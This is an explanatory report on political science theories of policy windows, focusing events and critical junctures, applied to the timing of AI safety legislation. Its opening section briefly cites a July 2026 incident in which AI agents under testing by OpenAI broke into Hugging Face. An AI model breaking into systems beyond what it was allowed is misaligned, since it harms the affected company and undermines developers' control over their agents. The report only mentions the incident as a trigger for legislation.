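# Timing and policy windows for AI safety legislation after a triggering event

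## What a policy window is and how one can be studied

A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal that opponents had blocked has a much better chance of becoming law. A disaster or scandal can open one, though some disasters lead to no law at all. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the federal government's power to track and intercept communications, on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the attacks of September 11 (First Amendment Encyclopedia). The House had passed it 357 to 66 and the Senate 98 to 1 (ProPublica). In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a proposal to expand background checks for gun buyers failed in the Senate by a vote of 54 in favor to 46 against because it needed 60 votes, as PBS NewsHour reported in *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale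 Background Checks* (2013).

The difference between these outcomes matters for AI safety legislation, meaning laws that would require developers of advanced AI systems to guard against serious harm. A research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may be politically feasible only in a crisis. American lawmakers have had a concrete incident to respond to since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

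### Terms

A triggering event, or shock, is an incident, disaster or disclosure after which people propose or demand legislation, whether or not they succeed.

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "policy window" in a 1984 book on how subjects reach the attention of the US government. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it as an often brief opportunity to join a problem, a policy and favorable politics, and so put the matter on the agenda. The agenda is the list of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention, and getting onto it is much easier than getting a law passed. Gun legislation reached the agenda after the Sandy Hook shooting, so a window opened in Kingdon's sense. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2013) lists seven gun amendments that the Senate voted on and rejected on April 17, 2013. Some would have tightened the law, and at least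 one would have loosened it by letting people carry certain concealed firearms across state lines. This report uses "policy window" more strictly, to mean a period when a proposal has a better chance of becoming law. The failed votes don't settle whether a window opened in that sense, because a shock that raises a bill's chances from 2 percent to 20 percent opens a window even though the bill will still fail four times out of five.

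A window can open without a shock. The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, also lists changes of administration or parliament and shifts in the national mood, and notes that some windows open on a predictable schedule. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds policy entrepreneurs, people or groups that work to attach a ready proposal to a problem when the chance comes.

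A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are less constrained than usual and have long-lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), describe a time when economic, cultural, ideological and organizational pressures on politics relax, so that powerful people have more options and their decisions matter more. The idea overlaps with that of a policy window, but an episode can be one without being the other. If Congress passed a law in a window and repealed it two years later, the episode would not be a critical juncture, because its effects didn't last. A decision to leave an industry unregulated might be one if it shaped the next thirty years, even though no bill passed.

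Path dependence is a process in which earlier steps make further steps in the same direction more likely. Suppose a legislature assigns the oversight of AI to its commerce department. The department hires specialists, companies learn its forms, and the sponsors of the next bill give it more duties because the specialists already work there. This process may end in lock-in, where an arrangement is so expensive to leave that it persists even if a better one exists. In the example, lawmakers might agree that another agency would do the job better but still decline to pay for the move.

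A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which someone can stop a bill. The US Congress has many, and several have time limits.

### How a bill becomes law in Congress

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes the usual route for a bill. A member of the House or Senate introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee with authority over the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, so the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup. Invited witnesses comment on the bill at a hearing, and committee members vote at a markup on changes and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A bill that the chair doesn't choose usually goes no further.

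In the House, majority-party leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. The House considers most of them under "suspension of the rules," a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. The House passed the PATRIOT Act this way. For most other bills, the House first adopts a special rule that sets the terms of debate, and can then pass them by a simple majority.

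The Senate is slower. No rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions, so senators can filibuster, which means delaying a vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. To end a filibuster, supporters must file a motion for "cloture," wait until the second following day of session, and win the votes of three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which takes only a simple majority. Supporters of a contested bill may need 60 votes twice, once to bring it to the floor and again to end debate on the bill itself. Senators can set these steps aside if nobody objects. The 60-vote threshold for the gun amendments came from such an agreement, and five of the seven failed despite winning a majority.

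Senate amendments usually do not have to relate to the subject of the bill, so a senator can try to attach a stalled proposal to a must-pass bill, one that Congress enacts every year or so, such as the defense authorization.

Both chambers have to pass identical text. The President then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which rarely happens.

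A policy window can also close on a date known in advance, whatever the state of public attention. A Congress lasts two years, and when it ends, unfinished bills die and their sponsors have to start over. A shock in the first spring of a Congress leaves about 20 months to pass a bill. The July 2026 breach left less than six, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Five questions

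Claims about windows often run several questions together, and the evidence for one may say little about another. Five of them recur throughout the subject:

1. Does a shock open a window? To answer this, a researcher compares how often laws pass after a shock with how often they pass on similar subjects without one.
2. How long does the window stay open? The chance of passage may fade along with public attention, or it may end abruptly with an election or the close of a Congress.
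3. Would the same law have passed without the shock, or at another time? A shock may be the reason that a law exists. It may also only bring forward a law that was coming, or change what the law contains.
4. Does the law last? A later legislature can repeal it or starve it of money, and a court can strike it down. It may also become so entrenched that nobody can improve it.
5. Can anyone foresee a window, or prolong one? Hogan and Doyle (2007), in *The Importance of Ideas*, complained that the existing frameworks for studying critical junctures were "entirely postdictive": scholars could identify a juncture only after the event. Anyone who has to decide whether to draft a bill now needs to know beforehand.

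A law that passed only because of a disaster could disappear within five years or last for generations, and so could a law that would have passed anyway.

### Why famous cases mislead

Disasters that lead to laws are better documented than disasters that lead to nothing, so people looking for examples of policy windows seldom find the failed cases. Yet these may well be the majority. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows for major policy change open, but most close before anyone can use them because attention moves on to another problem. If so, the famous reforms that followed disasters are exceptions, and anyone who generalizes from them will overstate the effect of disasters on policy.

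Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome they want to explain. Geddes's working paper *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* calls it one of the most durable conventions of comparative politics. One of her examples, quoted in the blog post *the subtle joys of selecting on* (2013), concerns economic growth. Analysts had studied fast-growing developing countries, noticed that all their governments kept tight control over labor, and argued that this control contributed to the growth. But they had not checked how many slow-growing countries controlled labor just as tightly. In the published article, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

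A hypothetical example shows how large the error here can be. Suppose a researcher lists 100 shocks, and a law on the subject followed within twelve months in 10 cases. For comparison, suppose there are also 900 twelve-month periods without a shock, on similar subjects.

| What the researcher counts | Cases | Cases with a law | Share with a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shocks that led to laws | 10 | 10 | 100% |
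| All shocks | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Periods without a shock, if laws are rare | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Periods without a shock, if laws are common | 900 | 90 | 10% |

A study that samples only the shocks that led to laws will find a law after every shock, which can mislead readers into thinking that shocks reliably produce laws. Suppose there were 100 shocks in all and ten led to laws, a rate of 10 percent. To judge whether that rate is high, we need to know how often laws pass without a shock, and collections of case histories nearly always lack this comparison. If the background rate is 1 percent, a shock multiplies the chance of a law by ten, and about nine of the ten laws would not have passed that year without one. If the background rate is also 10 percent, the shocks made no difference. The ten case histories could read the same in both cases.

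The table also shows that most policy changes can follow a crisis even when few crises lead to change. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a post on an online forum, holds that most policy change outside the "Overton window," the range of proposals that mainstream opinion treats as acceptable, comes from advocates who skillfully exploit a crisis. This is a claim about the share of changes that follow a crisis. With a background rate of 1 percent, it would be true of the invented laws, since 10 of the 19 (53 percent) followed a shock, but 90 of the 100 shocks led to no law. An advocate who plans to wait for a crisis needs to know the share of crises that lead to change.

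Chatham House's paper has a related difficulty because it draws its lessons from three crises: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It includes cautionary tales as well as good practice, so comparing the cases can suggest why one response went better than another. The comparison cannot support the larger claim that fast progress may require a crisis, which would have to be tested against international agreements that governments reached outside a crisis.

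Even a complete count can mislead if it covers too short a period. Suppose that one year after a shock, 10 percent of the affected subjects have a new law, compared with 1 percent of the others, and that after five years both groups are at 20 percent. The shocks brought laws forward but did not change how many passed within five years. A researcher who stopped counting after one year would correctly report a tenfold effect but miss that the other subjects later caught up.

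Researchers can reintroduce the original bias when they decide what to count. If they count an incident as a shock only when it caused a political uproar, they exclude the incidents that drew little political response. A safer definition uses something that does not depend on the response, such as the number of deaths or the cost of the damage. The definition of success matters as much. A disaster that leads to a state law but no federal one is a success in a data set that includes state laws and a failure in one that counts only federal laws. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, traces some of the disputes in this literature to disagreements over how to define the outcome and which cases to compare.

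Case histories are still useful for some questions. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to test rules for choosing cases, and found that the rules differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid conclusions about causes. A few well-chosen cases can therefore teach something about causes as well as about sequence. For critical junctures, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend tracing the decisions step by step and asking explicitly what would have happened had someone chosen differently. A historian who works this way can establish whether a draft bill existed before the disaster, who had been blocking it, and at which veto point the opposition gave way. These details are direct evidence on whether the law would have passed anyway. Estimating how often shocks produce laws requires the larger counts.

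## Theories of why windows open and close

Historians look for different details in such a case depending on their theory of how policy windows work. Researchers mainly use four theories, which American scholars published between 1972 and 1997. The theories differ on whether a window needs a shock to open, what closes it and whether anyone can predict it.

### Kingdon's multiple streams

Kingdon built his theory on 247 interviews he conducted between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to his book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. The theory departs from the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, look for solutions and choose the best one. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, trace the theory to the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), which describes organizations with unclear goals, too little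 time and changing participants. People in such organizations often start with a favorite solution and then look for a problem to attach it to.

Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of the issues that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of the proposals that specialists inside and outside government develop. The political stream covers elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. He cited urban mass transit as an example of a solution whose advocates look for problems to attach it to. They promoted it first as a way to cure traffic congestion, then to reduce pollution, and later to save fuel.

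A law becomes possible when someone joins the streams, which Kingdon called coupling. He mentioned airliner crashes among the events that can open a window, and an invented crash shows the steps:

1. For ten years, engineers refine a proposal to require collision-warning devices in airliners. They test prototypes, work out the cost and answer the airlines' objections. Congress takes no interest.
2. An election gives the aviation committee a new chair, who is more willing than the last one to regulate airlines.
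3. Two airliners collide. Officials who had accepted near misses as a fact of busy airspace now see them as a problem that the government should solve. The window opens.
4. A retired pilot who has promoted the device for years shows the chair that it would have warned both crews. The pilot is the policy entrepreneur, and this argument couples the proposal to the problem.
5. The chair schedules a markup, and the bill goes to the floor.

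The bill could fail if any of these parts were missing. Under the previous chair, the crash might have led only to a hearing. If the engineers had started work only after the crash, the public might have lost interest before they finished. Cairney and Zahariadis conclude that specialists may need to produce solutions before officials start paying attention. Similarly, Brookings says that a window can close before anyone has gathered enough evidence to support a workable solution.

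The Commons Library guide summarizes several reasons Kingdon gave for why windows close. People may think they have fixed the problem, or they may give up because the effort seems to be making no progress. The crisis may pass, or a key official may leave. Sometimes no single proposal emerges from the competing ones. People can be wrong in thinking the problem is fixed, so a weak law or a voluntary industry pledge could close a window as effectively as a strong law.

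Kingdon's theory predicts that laws will follow a shock quickly if a proposal was already in circulation, and rarely otherwise. It would count against the theory if bills drafted from scratch after a disaster passed as often as bills that existed beforehand. The theory predicts very little about how long a window lasts. Kingdon wrote that "windows do not stay open long," but he set no limit in weeks or months, so hardly any measured duration could prove him wrong.

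### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to mean a disaster, a symbol that caught on, or a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland thought this too broad (Birkland, 2018) and offered a stricter definition in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group of people, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time.

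A harm that builds up gradually, such as a slow rise in fraud committed with AI, doesn't meet this definition even if it does more damage than any single disaster. The condition that everyone learns at once matters because a company that knows about an accident a month before the public can prepare an explanation and brief friendly officials. When the news reaches everyone together, the company's critics can offer their own explanation just as early.

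What happens after a triggering event depends on who is ready to use it. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. The events could also lead interest groups to mobilize, and groups often worked to expand or contain the issue. Supporters of a new law present the event as proof that current policy has failed and try to draw more people into the dispute, while opponents might call the event a freak accident or say that existing rules are adequate.

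An event has less effect on policy when no organized group has a proposal to advance. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes shows how equally destructive events could lead to different debates. Seismologists and engineers formed a professional community that pressed for measures to reduce earthquake damage, so an earthquake could lead to a debate about prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and Congress concentrated on relief for the victims.

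Birkland's theory predicts a jump in official attention soon after the event, and more pressure for new policy where advocates are already organized. The theory would lose support if official attention were no higher after events that meet the definition than in ordinary periods, or if organized and unorganized fields responded alike.

The theory could become circular, though. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, acknowledges that their effects differ between periods and policy fields, and that not every event has them. If researchers called a disaster a focusing event only when politicians responded to it, the theory could never be proved wrong. Birkland guarded against this by defining *potential* focusing events, which researchers can identify from an event's features before knowing how anyone responded.

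### Baumgartner and Jones's punctuated equilibrium

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain why many policies barely change for decades and then change drastically within a few years. They called their theory punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability in species interrupted by bursts of change.

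Their explanation of stability begins with limited attention. Congress can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to specialists. The specialists on a given subject may be one committee, one agency and the industry that agency oversees. If this group keeps others out, it has a policy monopoly. The monopoly relies on a favorable "policy image," the way people understand the subject. Outsiders have little reason to get involved as long as they see the subject as technical.

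Negative feedback keeps the arrangement stable by counteracting disturbances, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. When critics complain, the committee holds a hearing and the agency adjusts a rule. The critics lose momentum, and policy stays roughly where it was.

The monopoly breaks down when critics change the image and find another venue, an institution that also has authority over the subject. This might be a court, a state legislature or a rival committee, whose members owe nothing to the old arrangement. A victory there attracts press coverage, which attracts more critics, who try more venues. Through this positive feedback, a small disturbance can lead to a large change in policy.

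Nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Most coverage presented nuclear power as progress. Doubts about safety grew in the late 1960s, and opponents took them to the courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Congress voted to split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. The monopoly had already collapsed by the time of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, so the accident could not have started the change.

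The theory predicts that most policy changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and moderate ones are scarcer than they would be if governments adjusted policy steadily. It doesn't predict when a window will open. A period of rapid change can last several years, as it did for nuclear power, and it ends when a new group gains control of the subject. The theory would be wrong if governments usually made moderate changes in proportion to the seriousness of a problem. Large changes would also count against it if an intact policy monopoly made them while the public's view of the subject stayed the same.

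Venues also help explain why people fight over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Advocates of AI legislation who lose in Congress can still go to a state legislature. A federal law that preempted state rules would take that option away.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm about most domestic "crises" in the United States doesn't track real conditions. Interest rises and then gives way to boredom, usually before anyone has solved the problem. Downs divided the process into five stages:

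1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public notices.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, brings alarmed discovery and "euphoric enthusiasm." People suddenly see the problem and believe that society can solve it fairly quickly.
3. The public gradually realizes the cost. A solution would take a great deal of money, and it would also take something away from people who benefit from the current arrangement. Cars cause congestion and smog, for instance, but they also let millions of people travel more easily.
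4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others are bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own stage of discovery.
5. In the post-problem stage, attention is low but occasionally revives. The agencies and programs that the government created during the alarm almost always survive and often have some effect.

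The stages are the best-known part of the theory (Gupta 2015), but Downs also specified which problems pass through them. Such a problem harms a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, and results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. It also is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being so, as when television networks no longer have riots to show every night. AI fits part of this description, because an AI system that breaks into a company directly harms few people, and many people benefit from AI products. It is harder to say whether the subject will stop being exciting.

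Downs's theory implies that a law is most likely to pass after the public becomes alarmed and before it understands the cost of solving the problem. The window then closes even though the problem remains. Downs let the length of each stage vary by issue, so the theory predicts the order of events but not their timing. It would be wrong if attention to problems of this kind usually stayed high until they were solved, or if it rose and fell with their actual severity. Critics have faulted Downs for neglecting links between issues and the ways attention can last.

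Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested part of the theory on the American federal government. They measured government activity by changes in federal organizations and compared it with public opinion. Activity in a field peaked either when public concern did or in the period immediately afterward. That fits the claim that governments build institutions while people are paying attention, but it doesn't establish that attention was the cause, because politicians who plan to create an agency also make speeches that raise public concern.

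Those institutions are less certain to survive than Downs suggested. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson's administration set up to fight poverty and still existed in 1972. Congress replaced the office with another agency in 1975 and closed that one in 1981, although some of the office's programs, including Head Start for young children, continue.

### Predictable and unpredictable windows

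Policy windows can open predictably, with elections, budgets and the renewal of expiring laws, or without notice, after disasters. Kingdon thought purely random windows were rare. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, sorted Kingdon's examples into four types and looked for each in Canada. He counted how often members of the federal parliament mentioned six issues between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse and capital punishment.

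| Type of window | What opens it | What Howlett found |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A scheduled event, such as an election or a budget | Some link to scheduled events for all six issues |
| Spillover | A window that is already open for a related issue | A strong link between Native affairs and the constitution (correlation 0.52) and a weak one between nuclear power and acid rain (0.10) |
| Discretionary | A politician's decision to raise an issue of public concern | Newspaper coverage of capital punishment rose two months before mentions in parliament; a weaker link between crime rates and mentions of drugs |
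| Random | An accident or crisis | No evidence |

Mentions of all six issues rose around the throne speech, in which the Canadian government announces its plans for a session of parliament. Combined mentions also tended to be high shortly before and after elections. Howlett concluded that the most scheduled types of window were the most common, as Kingdon had expected, and advised people who want to influence policy to plan around them. In the United States, the start of a new Congress and the annual defense authorization offer comparable dates.

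There is some evidence for routine windows, but it is weak. The correlations with throne speeches ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, so the speeches account for roughly 1 to 5 percent of the variation in mentions. Howlett urged caution because he had studied only six issues. He also measured talk in parliament rather than the passage of laws.

Howlett's finding on random windows is weaker still. He used spectral analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into regular cycles, and reasoned that no cycle would stand out if windows opened at random. Cycles stood out for every issue; mentions of acid rain, for example, rose and fell every six and twelve months. But parliaments meet and adjourn by the calendar, which would produce cycles even if accidents mattered a great deal. The years he covered include Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and he didn't test whether mentions of nuclear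 power jumped after either one. His result is therefore little evidence about whether shocks open windows. Stuart Soroka criticized Howlett's work on agenda-setting in 1999, and Howlett (1999) replied in the same issue of the journal.

Howlett noted that Baumgartner and Jones see the process as much more random than Kingdon did. Advocates who agree with Kingdon can prepare for known dates, while those who agree with Baumgartner and Jones have more reason to keep pressing in several venues, since nobody can tell which attempt will set off a larger change.

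### Can anyone test multiple streams?

Critics have long complained that multiple streams theory explains events only after they happen. The theory fits whether or not a law passes after a disaster, because a researcher can report afterward either that the streams came together or that they didn't, perhaps because the politics weren't ready. *John W. Kingdon*, a handbook chapter on his book, identifies coupling and the window as potentially the book's most difficult parts theoretically, and any prediction about timing needs both.

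Jones and colleagues reviewed more than 300 articles published between 2000 and 2013 and found that researchers used Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their meaning. Two studies might therefore both report an open window after measuring different things.

Later scholars have tried to repair the theory. In *Markets, States, and Public Policy* (1995), Zahariadis extended it from agendas to decisions by comparing the sale of state-owned companies in Britain and France. In *Straightening the Three Streams* (2015), Herweg, Huss and Zohlnhöfer distinguished an agenda window, which is Kingdon's original kind, from a decision window, in which supporters try to win a majority for a particular bill. After Sandy Hook, gun legislation had an agenda window, but its supporters could not get the votes. The three scholars also proposed testable hypotheses, including that a problem is more likely to open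 a window the more it threatens policymakers' chances of re-election.

DeLeo and colleagues describe an international network of researchers who now work from shared hypotheses of this kind. They counted 334 articles between 2014 and 2022 that explicitly applied Kingdon's theory, and the yearly number rose from 19 to 59. Of these, 261 used the theory to explain a particular case or subject, and 73 combined it with other theories of policymaking. The theory is popular, but a case study that fits its terms to a known outcome doesn't answer the objection.

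Researchers could fairly test the multiple streams framework by making a prediction before the next shock. They could list the AI bills now before a legislature and rate each one on whether its text is complete, whether it has an active sponsor and whether the committee chair supports it. After the shock, they could check which bills passed. If the highly rated bills did no better than the others, the framework would have failed the test.

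## Theories of critical junctures, path dependence and lock-in

Kingdon, Birkland and Downs mainly wanted to explain how subjects gain attention and how laws pass. Scholars of critical junctures usually work backward from an institution that has lasted, such as an agency or a party system, to find the period when people could have built it differently. Their work bears on how much a law that Congress writes in the weeks after a shock would constrain later legislatures.

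### From shock to legacy

Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, set out a sequence that other scholars still build on. They applied it to eight Latin American countries whose governments had to decide how to treat a growing labor movement:

1. Antecedent conditions are the state of affairs before the change. In some of the countries, landowners firmly controlled rural workers and had great influence over the state. In others they were losing that control.
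2. A cleavage or a shock sets off the change. A cleavage is a deep division in society, such as the one between owners and workers, while a shock is sudden. In Latin America, class conflict grew in the cities and export industries, and several countries had insurrectionary strikes.
3. The critical juncture is the period in which people build new institutions. Governments legalized unions and regulated their activities. Some did this under authoritarian rule in order to control workers, and others did it to win workers' political support.
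4. The legacy is the lasting result. Unions ended up with ties to different kinds of parties, and these ties affected the stability of governments for decades.

Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, warn against treating a shock as the critical juncture itself, as people often do. In their terms, the September 11 attacks were a shock, and the candidate for a critical juncture is the period of legal change that followed, which produced the PATRIOT Act. A shock may also not lead to a critical juncture. The Great Depression, though dramatic, did not directly contribute to the labor politics that Collier and Collier studied.

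The legacy of a critical juncture may emerge only after years of reversals, so an observer who looks too early may mistake a backlash for the legacy. For example, a government that favors unions may provoke a coup, the generals may suppress the unions, and a later elected government may restore some of what the unions lost. The political scientist James Mahoney calls this a reactive sequence.

An arrangement can also last for reasons that have nothing to do with its origin. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe distinguished historical causes, whose effects keep reproducing themselves after the cause has gone, from constant causes, which operate every year. For example, Latin American workers in isolated mines and oilfields tended to strike often, so strikes might have stayed frequent where those industries were large, whatever the government had done about unions decades earlier. Similarly,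 a weak AI law might survive for twenty years because the same companies lobby against a stronger one every year, rather than because the weak law itself prevents a stronger one.

### How critical is a juncture?

Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture by choice rather than change, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or afterward. The period must be short compared with the process that follows, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the next year.

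They propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The probability jump is the increase in the probability of the eventual outcome, and it counts for more if the outcome was nearly certain by the end of the juncture. Temporal leverage compares how long the effects lasted with how long the juncture did. They combine the two in a formula:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

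P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the probability afterward. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps very old events from scoring high merely because of their age.

Suppose Congress spends two months deciding which agency should oversee AI, and its decision raises the probability that the chosen agency will be in charge twenty years later from 0.1 to 0.6. The score is about 1.6. Now suppose a one-day committee vote, held ten days before a bill's final passage, raises the probability of passage from 0.9 to 0.95. The score is about 0.1, although the vote came much closer to the result. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, since nobody can assign precise probabilities to past events. The formula makes explicit what historians already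 compare when they argue about which moment mattered most.

Capoccia and Kelemen's main example is the European Union, whose treaties gradually came to work like a constitution. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides national law. Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that these landmark rulings were a critical juncture. National courts and governments took until 1979 to accept them fully. The court also wanted to extend its authority and had a steady flow of cases, so it might well have made the same rulings later.

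They find a better candidate in Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts ask the European court how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested the article, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. The European court built its authority on the cases that national courts referred to it under the article. By the same reasoning, an obscure clause in an AI law, such as one letting an agency demand records, could matter more than the provisions lawmakers fought over.

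Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture by the presence of choice, so they hold that one can end without change. If decision-makers seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it, the period was a "near miss" and still counts. Collier and Munck disagree, writing "no legacy, no critical juncture." After the Sandy Hook shooting, the proposal for wider background checks fell six votes short in the Senate. Capoccia and Kelemen could count that period as a juncture for gun policy if six more senators might realistically have voted yes, but Collier and Munck could not, because it produced no new institution.

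The dispute over whether near misses count as critical junctures is partly about words, but it affects research. Scholars who leave out near misses select their cases by outcome and can't learn why some openings lead to nothing. Including them raises a different problem, because researchers must show that the failed change could have succeeded.

### Does timing or prior structure decide the outcome?

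In *What is a Critical Juncture?*, Soifer (2009) distinguishes two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the usual limits on what people can do, as when a disaster makes an industry's allies in Congress afraid to defend it. Productive conditions, such as a finished bill with a determined sponsor, determine what people build while those limits are loose. In this account the two conditions have to overlap, so the same bill fails if it arrives after the allies are willing to defend the industry again.

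Dan Slater and Erica Simmons (2010) put more weight on conditions before the juncture. They use the term "critical antecedents" for differences between countries that predate a shared shock and combine with events during the juncture to send the countries in different directions. James Robinson gives an account of this kind in the book that Collier and Munck introduce in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (2022). He treats the European colonization of the Americas as a single shock with different results. Britain had a constitutional monarchy and Spain an absolute one, and indigenous societies differed in density and organization. These differences help explain why colonial institutions, and later economic growth, diverged between North America and Spanish America.

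Several cases are hard to explain by prior conditions alone. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* cites Thomas Ertman's study of the 1832 Reform Act, which changed how Britain elected its parliament. Demand for reform had risen in hard times and fallen in good ones since the mid-eighteenth century. Ertman attributes the reforms of 1827–1835 to decisions by a few politicians, above all Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Stathis Kalyvas found an even looser link between conditions and results in the rise of Europe's Catholic parties. The Church and conservative politicians opposed forming such parties, but their moves against anticlerical liberals produced them anyway. In France, the conditions looked right but no such party emerged.

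Prior conditions also don't determine how people define a crisis. Mark Blyth, whose work Capoccia discusses, argues that powerful groups compete to define an economic crisis and then propose institutions to solve it as they have defined it. In the 1970s, business groups persuaded others to accept policies aimed at inflation, although the groups' economic position didn't make that outcome inevitable. Birkland describes interest groups competing in much the same way to define a disaster.

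Both answers allow for structure and choice, and they differ over how much each contributes, which depends on the case. Soifer calls himself agnostic about the proportion, and Slater and Simmons say that antecedents combine with choice. American states offer a natural comparison, since they learn of a national incident on the same day. If the states that pass AI laws afterward are the ones that already had specialized committees and few large technology companies, prior structure explains most of the result. If similar states diverge because one legislature was in session and the other had adjourned, timing explains more.

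### Increasing returns and the Pólya urn

The economist W. Brian Arthur offered one explanation of what sustains a juncture's legacy: increasing returns, in which each step in one direction increases the benefit of another step in the same direction. Capoccia and Kelemen quote his example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. As more drivers choose the left, it becomes safer for the next driver. Small accidents, such as a dog running into the road, may decide which side everyone eventually uses.

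The Pólya urn, a thought experiment named after George Pólya, shows why early steps have more influence. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same color, then repeats this many times.

If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the red share is 2/3. The next draw raises the share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the expected share is still 2/3. Later draws don't change the expected share either. The expected final red share is therefore 2/3 after a first red draw and 1/3 after a first blue draw, a difference of 1/3.

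Later draws matter less because the urn is fuller. After draw *n*, it holds *n* + 2 balls. The color of that draw changes the number of red balls by one, so it changes the share of red balls by 1/(*n* + 2).

| Draw | Balls in the urn afterward | Gap in the expected final red share |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 1/3 (33 percentage points) |
| 10th | 12 | 1/12 (8 points) |
| 100th | 102 | 1/102 (1 point) |

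Even after a first red draw, blue ends up with the majority one time in four. The final share can land anywhere between all blue and all red, so a plain Pólya urn rarely comes close to a single color. Near-total dominance by one color requires stronger feedback, in which the leading color is drawn more often than its share of the balls. Some of Arthur's models of competing technologies have this stronger feedback.

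The urn model also illustrates how historians can mistake a predictor of an outcome for a major cause of it. Someone who knows only that the hundredth draw was red should expect a final red share of 2/3, the same as if they knew only that the first draw was red. The hundredth draw predicts the result equally well because a red ball at that point suggests that the urn was already mostly red, but it has only about a thirtieth of the first draw's effect. Likewise, a law passed late in a process may be a good sign of where policy is heading without having had much influence on its direction.

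The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that increasing returns are especially common in politics. A bad agency doesn't face the competition that takes customers away from a bad product. Politicians rarely look past the next election, so they have little reason to accept losses now for an improvement that will come later. Constitutions also deliberately make many arrangements hard to change.

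Laws can reinforce themselves, much as each draw from a Pólya urn makes the same colour more likely to be drawn again. Companies that have already paid to comply save little from repeal, and may want the law to stay so that new competitors bear the same cost. Legislators give further duties to agencies that already have specialists, and people who benefit from a law organize to defend it.

These effects depend on enforcement. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whom Capoccia quotes, argue that people invest in skills and organizations suited to a rule when they expect it to last, and that these investments make the rule harder to replace. If governments often overturn or ignore rules, people don't invest, and the rules remain easy to overturn. For example, a company that never has to file an incident report has no reason to build a reporting department or defend the reporting law.

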